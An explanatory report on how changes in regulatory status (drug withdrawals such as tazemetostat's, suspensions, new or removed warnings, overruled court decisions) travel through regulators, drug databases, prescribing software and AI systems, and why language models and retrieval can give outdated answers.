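# Keeping AI Systems Current on Drug Withdrawals, Safety Warnings and Overruled Law

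## What regulatory status is and why AI systems lose track of it

Tazemetostat, sold as Tazverik, is a cancer medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2020 and that its maker, the French company Ipsen, withdrew from the US market on 9 March 2026. Until that day, doctors could prescribe it for follicular lymphoma, a slow-growing blood cancer. They no longer can, because the drug's regulatory status has changed. Regulatory status is what the responsible authority currently says about a product or rule, for example that it is approved, restricted, withdrawn, in force or overruled. The status of statutes and court decisions can change just as abruptly. An AI system that learned the old status keeps it until somebody retrains the system or gives it a newer document.

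### The withdrawal of tazemetostat

Ipsen (2026) announced that it was immediately withdrawing the drug for every approved use in every market where Ipsen itself sold it. The US FDA had approved it for follicular lymphoma that had returned or resisted earlier treatment, and for epithelioid sarcoma (a rare soft-tissue cancer) that surgeons could not remove completely. Both were accelerated approvals, which let a company sell a drug on early evidence (here, how many tumours shrank and for how long) while it runs a larger trial to confirm the benefit.

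Ipsen withdrew tazemetostat because of results from SYMPHONY-1, the confirmatory trial in lymphoma. All patients received lenalidomide and rituximab, along with either tazemetostat or a placebo. The FDA reported that by 6 March 2026, 18 of the 318 patients on tazemetostat (5.7%) had developed a new blood cancer, in most cases acute myeloid leukaemia or myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone-marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia. Nobody in the control arm had. Three of the 18 died, and in 14 the new cancer had not resolved. The FDA knew of the risk when it approved the drug, but the known rate then was 1.7%. Ipsen also withdrew the drug for sarcoma, although the trial had enrolled only lymphoma patients.

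Patients got different instructions depending on who told them about the withdrawal. Ipsen asked pharmacies to stop dispensing the drug, quarantine their stock and tell doctors to stop prescribing it, according to the notice that the California Board of Pharmacy (2026) passed on. It also asked them to tell patients to stop taking the tablets "right away" and contact their doctor immediately. The US health insurer Humana told its members the opposite in *Drug withdrawal for Tazverik® (tazemetostat)*: "Do not stop taking your medication. Talk to your doctor first." That advice is sensible for many recalls, where stopping suddenly is more dangerous than taking a faulty batch, but here it contradicted the manufacturer's. The only source Humana listed was Ipsen's press release, which contains no instruction for patients outside the company's own trials and access programmes.

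The FDA updated the official record more slowly than pharmacies responded. OncLive (2026), an oncology news site, reported the FDA's alert on 12 May, two months after Ipsen's announcement. The FDA withdrew the approval on 22 June at the request of Ipsen's subsidiary Epizyme, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Approval of TAZVERIK Cancer Drug* (2026), which summarizes the notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. So for fifteen weeks the drug was still formally approved even though nobody was supposed to take it.

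### Withdrawals, recalls and other changes of status

In a withdrawal, such as Ipsen's of tazemetostat (Tazverik), a maker or regulator removes a medicine from a market for some or all uses. A recall removes or corrects particular products or batches and may leave the medicine approved, so a patient with a bottle from a bad batch gets another bottle. People often confuse the two. The California board called Ipsen's action a "product recall", and Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription benefits for insurers and employers, listed it on its *Recall Notices* page. There the company promises to keep filling prescriptions from unaffected lots or other manufacturers where it can, but tazemetostat had no unaffected lots. Express Scripts' separate notice, *Ipsen Voluntarily Withdraws Tazverik* (2026), correctly advises stopping treatment at once and moving patients to something else.

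The legal definitions don't help much. The eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, limits recalls to products that the FDA considers to be in violation of the law and excludes a "market withdrawal". FDA guidance defines a market withdrawal as a removal or correction that involves a minor violation or none, and gives normal stock rotation as an example. Read literally, these definitions put a company that pulls a lawful drug over cases of leukaemia in the same category as one that rotates its stock. In China the same event was formally a recall. According to Ipsen's *Notice of Epizyme, Inc. voluntary product recall for Tazemetostat Hydrobromide Tablets (Tazverik®)*, Epizyme recalled every batch on the Chinese market and classed the recall as Class I, the most serious grade.

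A suspension halts a drug's use or sale, sometimes only for certain patients, without ending its authorisation. The UK regulator, the MHRA (2026), suspended avacopan, a drug for rare diseases that inflame small blood vessels, for new patients from 1 September 2026 after concluding that it could no longer rely on the drug's main trial. Existing patients can keep receiving it until 1 March 2027, when the MHRA intends to revoke the authorisation. The agency told them not to stop taking it before speaking to their specialist. Humana's advice, which was inappropriate for tazemetostat, would be right for these patients.

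Avacopan's status also varies by country. The EU had already revoked its authorisation in early August, according to Kansteiner (2026) in *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*. Existing patients in Canada can get the drug until 22 May 2027 under the transition plan in Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*. US regulators were still weighing a withdrawal at the end of August, according to Wexler in *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*. The name differs too. The UK product, formerly Tavneos, is now Avacopan Vifor, so a search under one name can miss notices under the other.

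A new warning doesn't change a drug's approval, but it does change what a doctor should check or tell the patient. Regulators and manufacturers announce new or changed risks in safety communications. The FDA's list of these, *Drug Safety Communications*, includes a January 2025 entry in which the agency added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US prescription label, about severe allergic reactions to the multiple sclerosis drug glatiramer. Warnings can also be removed, so an out-of-date answer can be too cautious as well as too lax. In January 2026, for example, the FDA asked the makers of GLP-1 drugs, which people take for diabetes and weight loss, to remove a warning about suicidal thoughts.

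When a regulator narrows a medicine's indications, or approved uses, the medicine stays approved for the remaining ones. Pembrolizumab (Keytruda) lost its approval for small cell lung cancer in March 2021 and one of its uses in stomach cancer in February 2022, according to FDA's *Withdrawn*, a list of withdrawn cancer approvals. Doctors still prescribe it for many other cancers. Answering yes to "Is Keytruda approved?" is therefore correct, but it doesn't tell a patient with small cell lung cancer that the drug is no longer approved for their disease.

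In law, a legislature repeals a statute when it ends it, and amends a statute when it rewrites part of it, much as a regulator narrows an indication. A higher court reverses a decision when it sets aside the result on appeal in the same case. A court overrules a decision when, in a later case, it rejects the rule that the decision laid down, as the US Supreme Court did in 2022 with *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision on abortion. A court can overrule one point of a decision and leave the others standing, and the highest court of one US state does not settle the law of another. Old law often still governs old events, so a lawyer handling a dispute over events in 2019 may need a statute repealed in 2023. Every rule, like every approval, has a validity interval, the period during which it applies.

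An overruled opinion stays in the law reports word for word. A separate document records that it is no longer binding, so lawyers use citators, which are services that show how later decisions have treated a case.

### How a language model comes by its answer

A language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Its developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the next predictions slightly better. Whatever the model has learned about tazemetostat is spread across those weights and mixed with everything else, so there is no dated entry for the drug that an editor could correct. Statements that recur often in the text tend to affect the weights more than rare ones, and for almost six years articles, guidelines and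 reference works described tazemetostat as an approved treatment.

Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff of December 2025 cannot have learned about the withdrawal in training. One with a cutoff in the autumn of 2026 was probably trained on both versions, but saw the old one far more often, and next-word prediction does not in itself favour the later statement. Researchers have tested how often models repeat the older one. People also keep using a model well after its cutoff, so its knowledge becomes more outdated each month.

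Retrieval is the usual remedy. When someone asks a question, software searches the web or a private collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The model's weights don't change, but it answers using both its training and those passages, so a model with a 2025 training cutoff can report a drug withdrawal from March 2026.

It can also receive an older document. Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of tazemetostat in follicular lymphoma. The approval notice from the FDA (2020) gives the dose as 800 mg by mouth, twice a day. The FDA's 2026 alert gives no dose, so a search that ranks pages by how closely they match the question may well put the 2020 notice first.

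Even a system that finds the right document can still give an outdated answer. Ipsen's press release about the withdrawal ends with a standard paragraph on the product that still lists the US uses in the present tense and describes them as approved. Retrieval software commonly splits long documents into passages and gives the model only the best matches. A model that received only that paragraph would have good reason to answer that the US uses are still approved.

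### From decision to advice

Five steps separate a change in regulatory status from a person who benefits from it. The first two are documented for tazemetostat, and the other three should follow from them.

| Step | What happens | For tazemetostat |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A company, regulator, legislature or court changes the status | Ipsen withdraws the drug; the FDA later withdraws the approval |
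| Announcement | The decision-maker makes the change public | Ipsen's press release and letters in March; the FDA's alert in May |
| Database entry | Publishers, hospitals and software firms record the new status | Pharmacies take the drug off their lists; prescribing software marks it as withdrawn |
| Retrieval or alert | The new status reaches a person or an AI system when it matters | A doctor who tries to order the drug sees a warning, or a search returns the withdrawal notice |
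| Advice acted on | Somebody gives the right advice and somebody follows it | The doctor ends the treatment and the patient stops taking the tablets |

Different people are responsible for each step, and few of them can see whether the next step has happened. On the day of Ipsen's announcement, the trade magazine Pharmacy Times (2026) advised pharmacists to remove tazemetostat from their formularies (the lists of medicines an institution supplies) and to update their clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings or advice. That left much of the third step to individual institutions.

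Official sources also have gaps. The FDA adds a use to its list of withdrawn cancer approvals only after it has published a Federal Register notice or updated the label. Tazemetostat was probably still missing from the list in April 2026, a month after pharmacies had orders to quarantine it. The French regulator, ANSM, instead updated its February 2021 page on the drug, *Tazverik* (2021). Since 31 March 2026, the page has carried a notice that patients can neither start the drug nor renew a prescription. An AI developer who saved the page in 2025 has a copy with the same title but without that notice.

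A user who gets an outdated answer cannot tell which step failed. Perhaps nobody updated the database, the search missed the notice, or the model received the notice but answered from its training anyway. Each fault needs a different fix, and a better model would reliably fix only the last.

### Why a status error differs from an invented fact

Status errors are harder to catch than invented court cases or journal articles, the best-known mistakes of language models, because a reader who looks for the source will find it. For example, a doctor who asks for proof that tazemetostat is an approved lymphoma treatment can get a link to the 2020 notice on the FDA's website, which reports that tumours responded in 69% of 42 patients who had a particular mutation. The FDA also hosts the drug's 2023 label. Both documents are genuine, and the model may quote them accurately. The 2020 notice even lists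 the risk of second cancers among its precautions, so an answer that draws on it can sound scrupulous.

The old answer was once correct, so checking its citation only confirms it. To discover the error, the reader has to look for a later document that the answer doesn't mention. Expertise may not help, since a specialist who prescribed the drug in 2024 remembers the same information the model learned.

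Developers could not fix this by deleting superseded material, meaning anything once correct or in force that has since been replaced or revoked. The 2020 notice is still the right source on what the FDA approved that year, and a court judging whether a doctor acted properly in 2024 will need the label that was current then. "Approved" is an incomplete answer without a date and a country, and for a drug like avacopan it also matters whether the patient has already started taking it.

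## How drug regulators decide and announce a change

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms and too short to reveal those that develop slowly, so regulators keep collecting reports of suspected side effects for as long as a medicine is on sale. A safety signal is a set of reports that might point to a new risk, or to a known risk that is worse than expected. Investigating a signal can take months or years, and the drug's regulatory status stays the same until someone decides to act. An AI system that calls the drug approved during that time is right, even if the drug later proves dangerous.

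### From a safety signal to a decision

Doctors, patients and manufacturers in the US send adverse event reports to the FDA's AEMS database, long known as FAERS. The FDA's quarterly list, *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*, names the drugs for which those reports have raised a possible concern. The FDA is reviewing the drugs on the list and may clear them.

If the FDA concludes that a drug's label needs a new warning, it can compel the manufacturer to add one. Congress gave it that power in 2007. According to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*, the agency can order revisions, set deadlines and enforce them instead of waiting for companies to volunteer. A company that receives such an order has 30 days to submit new wording or explain why it disagrees. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Safety labeling* that the FDA published draft guidance in September 2025 to update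 its 2013 advice on these orders to reflect a 2018 law.

Removing a drug from the US market against its maker's wishes takes much longer. Avacopan (Tavneos), the blood-vessel drug that regulators in the EU and UK have already acted against, is a current example. The FDA's drug centre concluded that the evidence no longer supported the drug's effectiveness and sent the manufacturer, ChemoCentryx, a notice offering a hearing, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026), a newsletter from a company that manages prescription benefits. If ChemoCentryx asks for a hearing, the FDA Commissioner decides whether to hold one and then whether to withdraw the approval. The drug can stay on sale in the meantime. The FDA had issued a safety communication about serious liver injury in March 2026. So in May a US doctor could find three accurate statements about the drug: a liver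 warning, a formal proposal to withdraw it, and a statement from ChemoCentryx's owner, Amgen, that the drug's approval status had not changed.

In the EU, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses signals and recommends what to do. For a medicine with an EU-wide authorisation, a second EMA committee then gives an opinion and the European Commission takes the binding decision. National regulators handle the medicines they authorised. The UK's MHRA collects reports through its Yellow Card scheme and makes its own decisions, with advice from the Commission on Human Medicines, an expert body.

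*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) lists the measures open to a regulator. The mildest is to add a reaction to the list of side effects, which is section 4.8 of an EU label. Warnings go in section 4.4, and contraindications, which identify patients who should not take the drug, go in section 4.3. A regulator can also have the company write to doctors or, in the US, require a boxed warning. The most severe measure is to suspend or revoke the licence. Regulators can combine these measures or use them in sequence, so a single drug may have a series of notices over several years, each superseding part of the one before.

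### How long withdrawals take

The same three researchers, at the University of Oxford, have measured how long harmful drugs take to leave the market. For their larger study, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched the World Health Organization's list of banned and restricted medicines, regulators' websites, medical databases and reference books. They found 644 products and excluded herbal and over-the-counter ones, those that companies had dropped for commercial reasons, and a few others. For each of the remaining 462, they looked up the years of the first published report of the harmful reaction and the first withdrawal in any country.

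The median gap between the two was six years, and for a quarter of the products it was 15 years or more. For products launched after 1960, the median was three years. These figures count only the time until the first country acted, so patients elsewhere often waited longer.

It is harder to tell whether regulators have become faster. Recent drugs were first withdrawn sooner after launch, but Onakpoya and colleagues attribute this mainly to earlier reports of harm. They found no consistent shortening of the gap between report and withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960, although from 1985 onwards more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the full data set. The method also makes withdrawals of recent drugs look faster, because a drug launched in 2005 could enter a data set ending in 2013 only if it was withdrawn within eight years,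 while a drug launched in 1960 had half a century to be withdrawn.

One reason for the delays is weak evidence. In 71% of cases, the best evidence before the withdrawal was case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients and seldom establish whether the drug caused the harm. That share fell to 35% (9 of 26) for withdrawn products launched between 2000 and 2008.

The 2015 study covered 95 drugs for which a regulator or company gave deaths as a reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, 12 in the second year, and 38 (47%) later. Drugs that killed through overdose took an average of 13 years to be withdrawn, compared with four years for drugs that killed at normal doses.

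Withdrawals also vary widely between countries. Only 43 of the 462 products left the market worldwide, and 179 (39%) left it in just one country. Of the 95 drugs linked to deaths, at least 16 were still on sale somewhere after two or more other countries had withdrawn them. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole dates from 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it with a changed label. Regulators sometimes chose different measures for the same risk. When the diabetes drug troglitazone caused fatal liver damage, it left the UK market, while the US at first changed the label to require closer liver monitoring.

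Onakpoya and colleagues counted 63 withdrawn products in Africa and 309 in Europe, excluding worldwide withdrawals. They conclude that harmful drugs probably stay on sale longer in Africa, which is plausible, but their data can't show how large the difference is. They did not know which countries had approved each drug, and a country can't withdraw a drug that was never sold there. As of 2009, more than half of African countries had no website for their drug regulator, so some withdrawals may have left no record that a researcher in Oxford or a web crawler could find.

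### Who sends the notices

Once a regulator or company has decided, the news goes out in several forms.

| Notice | Who sends it | Who receives it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety communication | The regulator; in the US, the FDA issues Drug Safety Communications | Health professionals and the public, through websites and mailing lists | A web page in ordinary prose |
| Letter to health professionals | Usually the manufacturer, often at the regulator's request | Individual doctors and pharmacists | A posted letter, an email or a PDF file |
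| Safety bulletin | The regulator; in the UK, the MHRA publishes *Drug Safety Update* | Subscribers and website readers | Articles in ordinary prose |
| Label change | The manufacturer proposes or accepts new wording and the regulator approves it | Anyone who consults the label | Structured files in the US; mostly PDF files in the EU and UK |
| Recall notice | The company tells its customers and the regulator publishes a notice | Wholesalers, pharmacies and hospitals, and sometimes patients | Structured records in the US; mostly web pages elsewhere |

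A program can download nearly all of these, but only the structured ones have separate fields for the product, the date and the type of change. Software has to interpret the text of a safety communication to identify, for example, that a drug is now unsuitable for patients with kidney disease. Language models do this well, so prose is less of an obstacle than it was ten years ago, but programs still have no access to letters that exist only on paper.

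European regulators call the letters Direct Healthcare Professional Communications. They typically go out by post in Ireland, while the Dutch regulator has sent them mainly by email since October 2024 (Ryan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026, *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*).

Notices about the same change can appear months apart. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it was removing several risk statements from the boxed warnings on menopausal hormone therapies, including those on breast cancer and probable dementia. By 12 February 2026 it had approved new labels for six products, and 29 companies had submitted proposed changes, according to the WSU Drug Information Center (2026), a service at Washington State University. Many of these products therefore still carried the old warnings three months or more after the announcement.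 During that time, a system would have given the old warning if it checked only the label, or described labels that did not yet exist if it relied on the announcement.

### Official data that software can read

The US goes furthest in publishing machine-readable drug information, but no single feed covers every change. FDA's *Postmarket Drug Safety Information for Patients and Providers*, an index page, links separately to Drug Safety Communications, orders to change labels, safety alerts, potential signals and the label-change database.

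The FDA designed its Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes database partly for companies that supply prescribing software. It lists changes made since January 2016 to the safety sections of drug labels, such as boxed warnings, contraindications, side effects and drug interactions. The agency used to post these changes monthly, so one approved early in a month could take four or five weeks to appear. According to the medical news site MDedge, the database cut this delay to days in most cases, and software can download the entries as a table or subscribe to a feed. This doesn't include the time software suppliers then take to pass a change on.

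FDA's *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) Database Overview* explains that the database excludes changes to a drug's approved uses and dosage, so a cancer drug can lose an approved use without an entry appearing. The database also leaves out generic drugs, over-the-counter drugs, vaccines and blood products. For example, WSU Drug Information Center's *FDA Activity Newsletter* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the FDA told the makers of all products containing carbidopa and levodopa, a standard treatment for Parkinson's disease, to warn that the drugs can cause vitamin B6 deficiency and related seizures. The database will not include label changes for the generic versions, although the warning applies equally to them.

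A recent entry also doesn't prove that a drug is on sale. According to the search page of FDA's *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) Database*, discontinued products still receive label changes as long as their approval remains active. The same page explains that underlining marks new words. A program that strips out formatting, as many do before passing text to a language model, would lose the distinction between the added warning and the wording around it.

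DailyMed, a website run by the US National Library of Medicine, fills some of these gaps. It publishes the full labels that companies submit to the FDA, including those of generic and over-the-counter drugs. The files use a format called Structured Product Labeling, which tags each section with a code so that software can extract the boxed warning or the approved uses. Each label also has a permanent identifier and a version number, and DailyMed keeps earlier versions. But a widely used generic may have dozens of labels, one for each manufacturer or repackager. The companies update them at different times, so two labels for the same medicine can carry different warnings on the same day.

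openFDA is a free FDA service that lets programs query several of the agency's data sets, among them drug labels, side-effect reports and recalls. A developer can ask for every recall of a given drug and get back records with fields for the product, the reason, the date and the class of recall. This is about as convenient as official safety data gets. Yet the FDA tells users not to rely on openFDA for decisions about medical care, and specifically advises against using the recall records to alert the public or to follow a recall's progress. A side-effect report in openFDA does not show that the drug caused the problem, either. A chatbot that treated a thousand such reports as a regulator's warning would be inventing a change of status.

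The EMA offers downloadable tables of the authorisation status of medicines it has assessed, but the labels are mainly PDF files. The agency began piloting structured electronic labels in 2023.

### The stall of April 2025

An official feed can also stop updating. Katie Rowley's column on new side effects for MedShadow, a US non-profit that covers drug safety, draws on the FDA's label-change database. In April 2025 she noticed that no updates had appeared for more than 20 days, though she was used to seeing them at least every four days or so. MedShadow (2025) reported that the database had received 773 updates in the 13 months to the end of March, about 59 a month, including 92 in March. By 24 April there had been none for that month.

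The FDA lost many staff in job cuts on 1 April. A pharmacist on the agency's information line told MedShadow that the restructuring of its parent department, Health and Human Services, had delayed updates to many databases, but could not say when updates would return to normal.

Other data sources also had problems, according to current and former officials quoted in Axios' *Key FDA drug data goes missing amid DOGE cuts* (2025). Most new entries in the FDA's main drug database lacked labelling information, and updates to the directory of drug codes were late. The database of drugs made and sold in the US went without updates until a few laid-off employees agreed to come back part-time. Public alerts slowed because a new rule required the department to approve them. An alert about a joint-pain supplement that contained undeclared drugs took two weeks instead of the usual few hours. Recalls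 still appeared on time.

The exact date when the label-change database restarted is unclear. It had probably restarted by November 2025, when MedShadow was carrying a column on new liver warnings for multiple sclerosis and epilepsy drugs, and had certainly restarted by the following spring, since MedShadow's *FDA Side Effects Update* (2026) drew on it for columns between April and June. On 25 November 2026 the database was online and searchable by drug name or date. The FDA may not have added all the changes it approved during the stall, so anyone using the database as a complete history should check the spring of 2025 against the labels themselves.

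Software that checked the feed every day in April 2025 would have found nothing new each time, just as it would on days when there was nothing to announce. Rowley caught the failure because she knew how often entries normally appeared. A program could apply the same test and raise an alarm after, say, ten days without an entry, but only if its developer had thought to include that check.

### Whether announcements change prescribing

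Doctors don't always act on a notice, even when it reaches them. Researchers usually study this with an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to monthly or quarterly prescribing figures from before the notice, extend it past that date, and compare the prediction with what doctors prescribed.

*Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) reviews 40 studies of 25 British notices. The studies used very different methods, and about half used no statistics or unsuitable ones, so Weatherburn's team re-analysed the figures in the same way wherever the data allowed. Their main result pools 24 studies to estimate the change in prescribing of the drug concerned 12 months after the notice.

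| Notice | Average change in prescribing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the product | −78% | −60% to −96% |
| Restriction or change of approved use | −34% | −12% to −55% |
| "Be aware" message with no specific advice | −11% | −8% to −15% |
| Any notice sent by letter | −47% | −27% to −68% |
| Any notice published in a bulletin | −13% | −6% to −20% |

The figure for withdrawals falls short of 100% partly because one of them, of the painkiller co-proxamol, took place in stages over two years.

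These averages probably overstate the effect of an ordinary warning. Of the 40 studies, 26 concerned just four groups of drugs whose risks had received a lot of publicity, including antidepressants and contraceptive pills. Researchers are also more likely to study warnings that had a visible effect, and journals are more likely to publish those studies.

Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, avoided this problem by starting from regulators' own lists of notices. They screened 128 advisories and kept 24, issued in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US between 2009 and 2015. For each, they compared drug use with either that in a country that had not issued the same warning at the time or that in an earlier period. Australia served only as a comparison country. The data covered the 24 months before each advisory and the 11 months after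 the month of issue.

The 20 advisories without advice about dose reduced prescriptions by an average of 5.8% (confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%). Only five of them led to a fall of more than 10%. Before adjustment for the comparisons, the results for these 20 ranged from a 29% fall for the diabetes drug pioglitazone, after a warning about bladder cancer, to a 5.5% rise for methylphenidate, a treatment for attention deficit disorder. The average fall for the four advisories about dose was 1.9%, which could easily have been due to chance.

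For a typical new warning, 6% is a better guess than Weatherburn's 34% or 11%. It may be slightly low, because Morrow's team left out drugs that had another relevant event, such as a second advisory, within six months. Excluding these drugs makes the effect of a single advisory easier to isolate, but it also removes some of the most prominent safety scares.

The most recent review, *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications* (de Vries, Denig and colleagues, 2025), deals only with letters. It examined 60 publications on 31 letters issued in Europe since 2008, excluding letters about withdrawals, suspensions and recalls. It linked each message to the outcomes researchers had measured, such as prescribing or doctors' knowledge, and scored each outcome by the share of analyses that showed a significant effect in the intended direction. Of 103 outcomes, 30 (29%) scored high,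 28 intermediate and 24 low. The remaining 21 could not be scored, often because the publication described the figures without testing them.

This score measures how consistently letters had a detectable effect, not how large the effect was. Changes are easier to detect in larger data sets, so a tiny change can count as a success and a large one as a failure. The 29% therefore doesn't contradict the 47% average fall that Weatherburn and colleagues found after letters. Much of that fall came from withdrawals that the European review left out.

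### Why the effects vary

A withdrawal works mainly by cutting off supply, so it hardly depends on the doctor having read about it. A restriction requires the doctor to recognise the patients it covers and choose something else for them. A message to be aware of a risk leaves the prescribing decision to the doctor. These differences would explain the order of the British results, but the other two studies only weakly support this explanation. In Morrow's sample, prescribing fell by 11.1% after advisories with immediate, widely applicable prescribing advice and by 4.0% after the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The European review found that messages to be aware of a risk were about as likely to change prescribing as restrictions. The safest conclusion is that withdrawals work and that clearer instructions probably help.

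For some warnings, a fall in prescribing would be the wrong result. One of Morrow's advisories concerned clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots after heart attacks and strokes, and acquired haemophilia, a very rare bleeding disorder. Doctors rightly kept prescribing the drug, but they needed to recognise the disorder if it appeared, which prescription counts can't measure. Nor can these counts measure whether doctors followed advice about extra blood tests.

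Totals can mislead in other ways. After the FDA lowered the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem, the amount dispensed rose by almost 18% relative to the comparison. Doctors moved to weaker tablets, as the agency had advised, but the average quantity dispensed went up. A European letter restricted a hormone pill containing cyproterone because of the risk of blood clots. Prescribing fell overall, but the share going to the patients the restriction was meant to protect did not improve, according to research that de Vries and colleagues describe.

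The channel may also matter. Among British notices that restricted a drug's use, letters were followed by a 42% fall and bulletins by a 17% fall. But regulators tend to send letters about more urgent problems, which may explain some of the difference. News coverage, guidelines and the availability of another treatment also affect the result. In England, doctors began prescribing fewer antipsychotics to people with dementia in 2007, soon after a national guideline came out but without a new regulatory notice.

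Prescribing less of a risky drug does not always leave patients better off, since they may switch to something else. Weatherburn and colleagues found that prescribing of substitutes rose by 28% on average. In the few studies that measured patients' health, the outcomes regulators hoped to prevent fell by 10%, while unintended ones, such as abortions after a scare about contraceptive pills, rose by 7%.

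Regulators sometimes have to repeat a warning. European authorities restricted fluoroquinolone antibiotics in 2019, but doctors may have kept prescribing them outside the permitted uses until 2021, and a second letter followed in June 2023. Ryan and colleagues, who describe this case, surveyed 277 general practitioners and 219 community pharmacists in Ireland in 2024 about such letters. About 6% of the GPs they approached replied, and those who did were probably more interested in drug safety than most. Even so, of the 198 GPs who remembered receiving letters and acting on them in the previous five years, 17% had acted on every one, compared with 42% of pharmacists.

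About 44% of the GPs said that staff photocopied the letter and put it in colleagues' post trays, while 9% discussed it at a practice meeting. The obstacle they mentioned most often was time. When asked what would help, 93% of GPs and 90% of pharmacists chose an alert in the patient's electronic record at the point of care, but only 12% of the GPs had added such alerts themselves.

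## How drug databases and prescribing software pass the change on

Most of the Irish GPs and pharmacists who answered the 2024 survey wanted drug warnings to appear as alerts in the patient's electronic record. For an alert to appear, an editor has to turn the regulator's wording into data, a hospital or software company has to install the data, and the prescribing software has to recognise the drug when a doctor orders it. If any of these steps fails, the software keeps using the drug's old regulatory status.

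### From a new label to an alert

Suppose the FDA approves a new label for a blood pressure drug, which now says that patients must not take it with a particular antibiotic. In the US, an editor at a company that publishes a drug database, such as First Databank, would usually read the change in the FDA's database of label changes. The editor would then decide how serious the interaction is, write a short message for doctors and add an entry that pairs the codes for the two drugs. The company would send the entry to its customers in its next release.

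The hospital, or the company that supplies its software, loads the release into the electronic health record, which holds patients' notes and prescriptions. From then on, whenever a doctor orders the blood pressure drug, the software compares the codes on the patient's medication list with the new entry. If the list includes the antibiotic, the doctor sees the message.

Database editors have to read and assess a large number of safety changes. According to MDedge, the FDA made more than 1,500 safety changes to drug labels between January 2015 and July 2016, or about 80 a month. In the Netherlands, *A practical assessment protocol for clinically relevant P-glycoprotein-mediated drug-drug interactions* sets out how to assess one family of interactions, in which one drug changes how the body absorbs or removes another. The team plans to screen newly marketed drugs every month and to reassess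 an interaction when a regulator publishes something new. Its recommendations go into Pharmabase, one of two Dutch national drug databases, which reaches about 65% of community pharmacies and 45% of general practices, so any mistake would spread as widely as a good decision.

Editors can also leave out part of a warning. UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Drug information resources may miss parts of boxed warnings* (2011) describes an analysis that found the half-dozen most reputable electronic drug references of the time might omit key elements of some boxed warnings. That finding is 15 years old and is weak evidence about the same products today, but editors still have to shorten long labels.

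A published update may still need local approval before it is installed. Sweden's paediatric drug database, ePed, publishes updates every week, usually on a Thursday, and can publish at any time if urgent. A major update enters a region's health records only after the region's committee has accepted it, according to *The Swedish National Formulary for Children ePed*. Minor updates need no new approval. Local review gives doctors a chance to catch errors, but it also causes a delay that can differ between regions.

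### Which warnings can become rules

Few boxed warnings are as easy to automate as the invented blood pressure warning, which names two drugs that the software has codes for. In about 2011 the US had more than 400 boxed warnings, which divide as follows by the action they require.

| What the warning asks for | Share | What a rule would need |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid or take care with another drug | 4% | An accurate medication list |
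| Avoid or take care with a particular diagnosis | 9% | The diagnosis in coded form |
| Test the patient before treatment | 9% | Laboratory results |
| Repeat a test during treatment | 12% | Laboratory results, the start date and a timer |
| Inform the prescriber | 7% | A message when the doctor orders the drug |
| Inform the pharmacist, the person giving the drug, the patient or someone else | 22% | A link to whatever system that person uses |
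| No specific action | 37% | Nothing to check beyond the drug itself |

At the time, hospitals could easily have automated only a minority of these warnings. Many would have needed separate systems to exchange data, such as the doctor's software and the pharmacy's. Links between systems have improved, and language models can now find a diagnosis in a doctor's free-text notes, so hospitals could probably automate more of the warnings easily today.

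The last group includes warnings that a drug can cause fatal liver damage, with no mention of a test or a type of patient at higher risk. A rule for such a warning can only show the same message on every order, and doctors soon learn to ignore messages like that.

### Why a rule depends on drug codes

Rules identify drugs by code rather than by name because one medicine can have several brand names, and people misspell them. Two American coding systems matter most here.

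The National Drug Code (NDC) identifies a particular package from a particular company. According to FDA's *Revising the National Drug Code Format and Drug Label Barcode Requirements* (2026), its first segment identifies the company (the manufacturer, repackager or distributor), its second identifies the product, including its strength and form, and its third identifies the size and type of package. RxNorm, from the US National Library of Medicine, identifies the medicine regardless of who made it. All lisinopril tablets of the same strength share one RxNorm code but have many NDCs. RxNorm suits prescriptions because doctors usually prescribe a medicine and leave the choice of manufacturer to the pharmacy. Recalls normally concern one company's product, so NDCs are more suitable for them.

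Software often has to convert drug codes between formats, even within one coding system. The FDA's ten-digit NDCs come in three layouts, with segments of 4-4-2, 5-3-2 or 5-4-1 digits. Insurers use eleven digits in a 5-4-2 layout, so a program has to add a zero to whichever segment is short. If another program has already removed the hyphens, the digits alone don't show where the zero belongs. The FDA has decided to replace all these layouts with a single twelve-digit layout from 7 March 2033. For three years after that, drug labels may carry either the old or the new format, and the FDA advises companies to make sure their systems can handle both. A program that only compared the digits would treat the two versions of one code as different drugs.

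A rule about a class of drugs relies on a value set, a list of the codes for all the drugs in that class. Publishers often add drugs to their databases daily or weekly, so these lists need constant attention. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which a list or rule did not properly account for how patients take a drug, for example as a tablet, an injection or eye drops.

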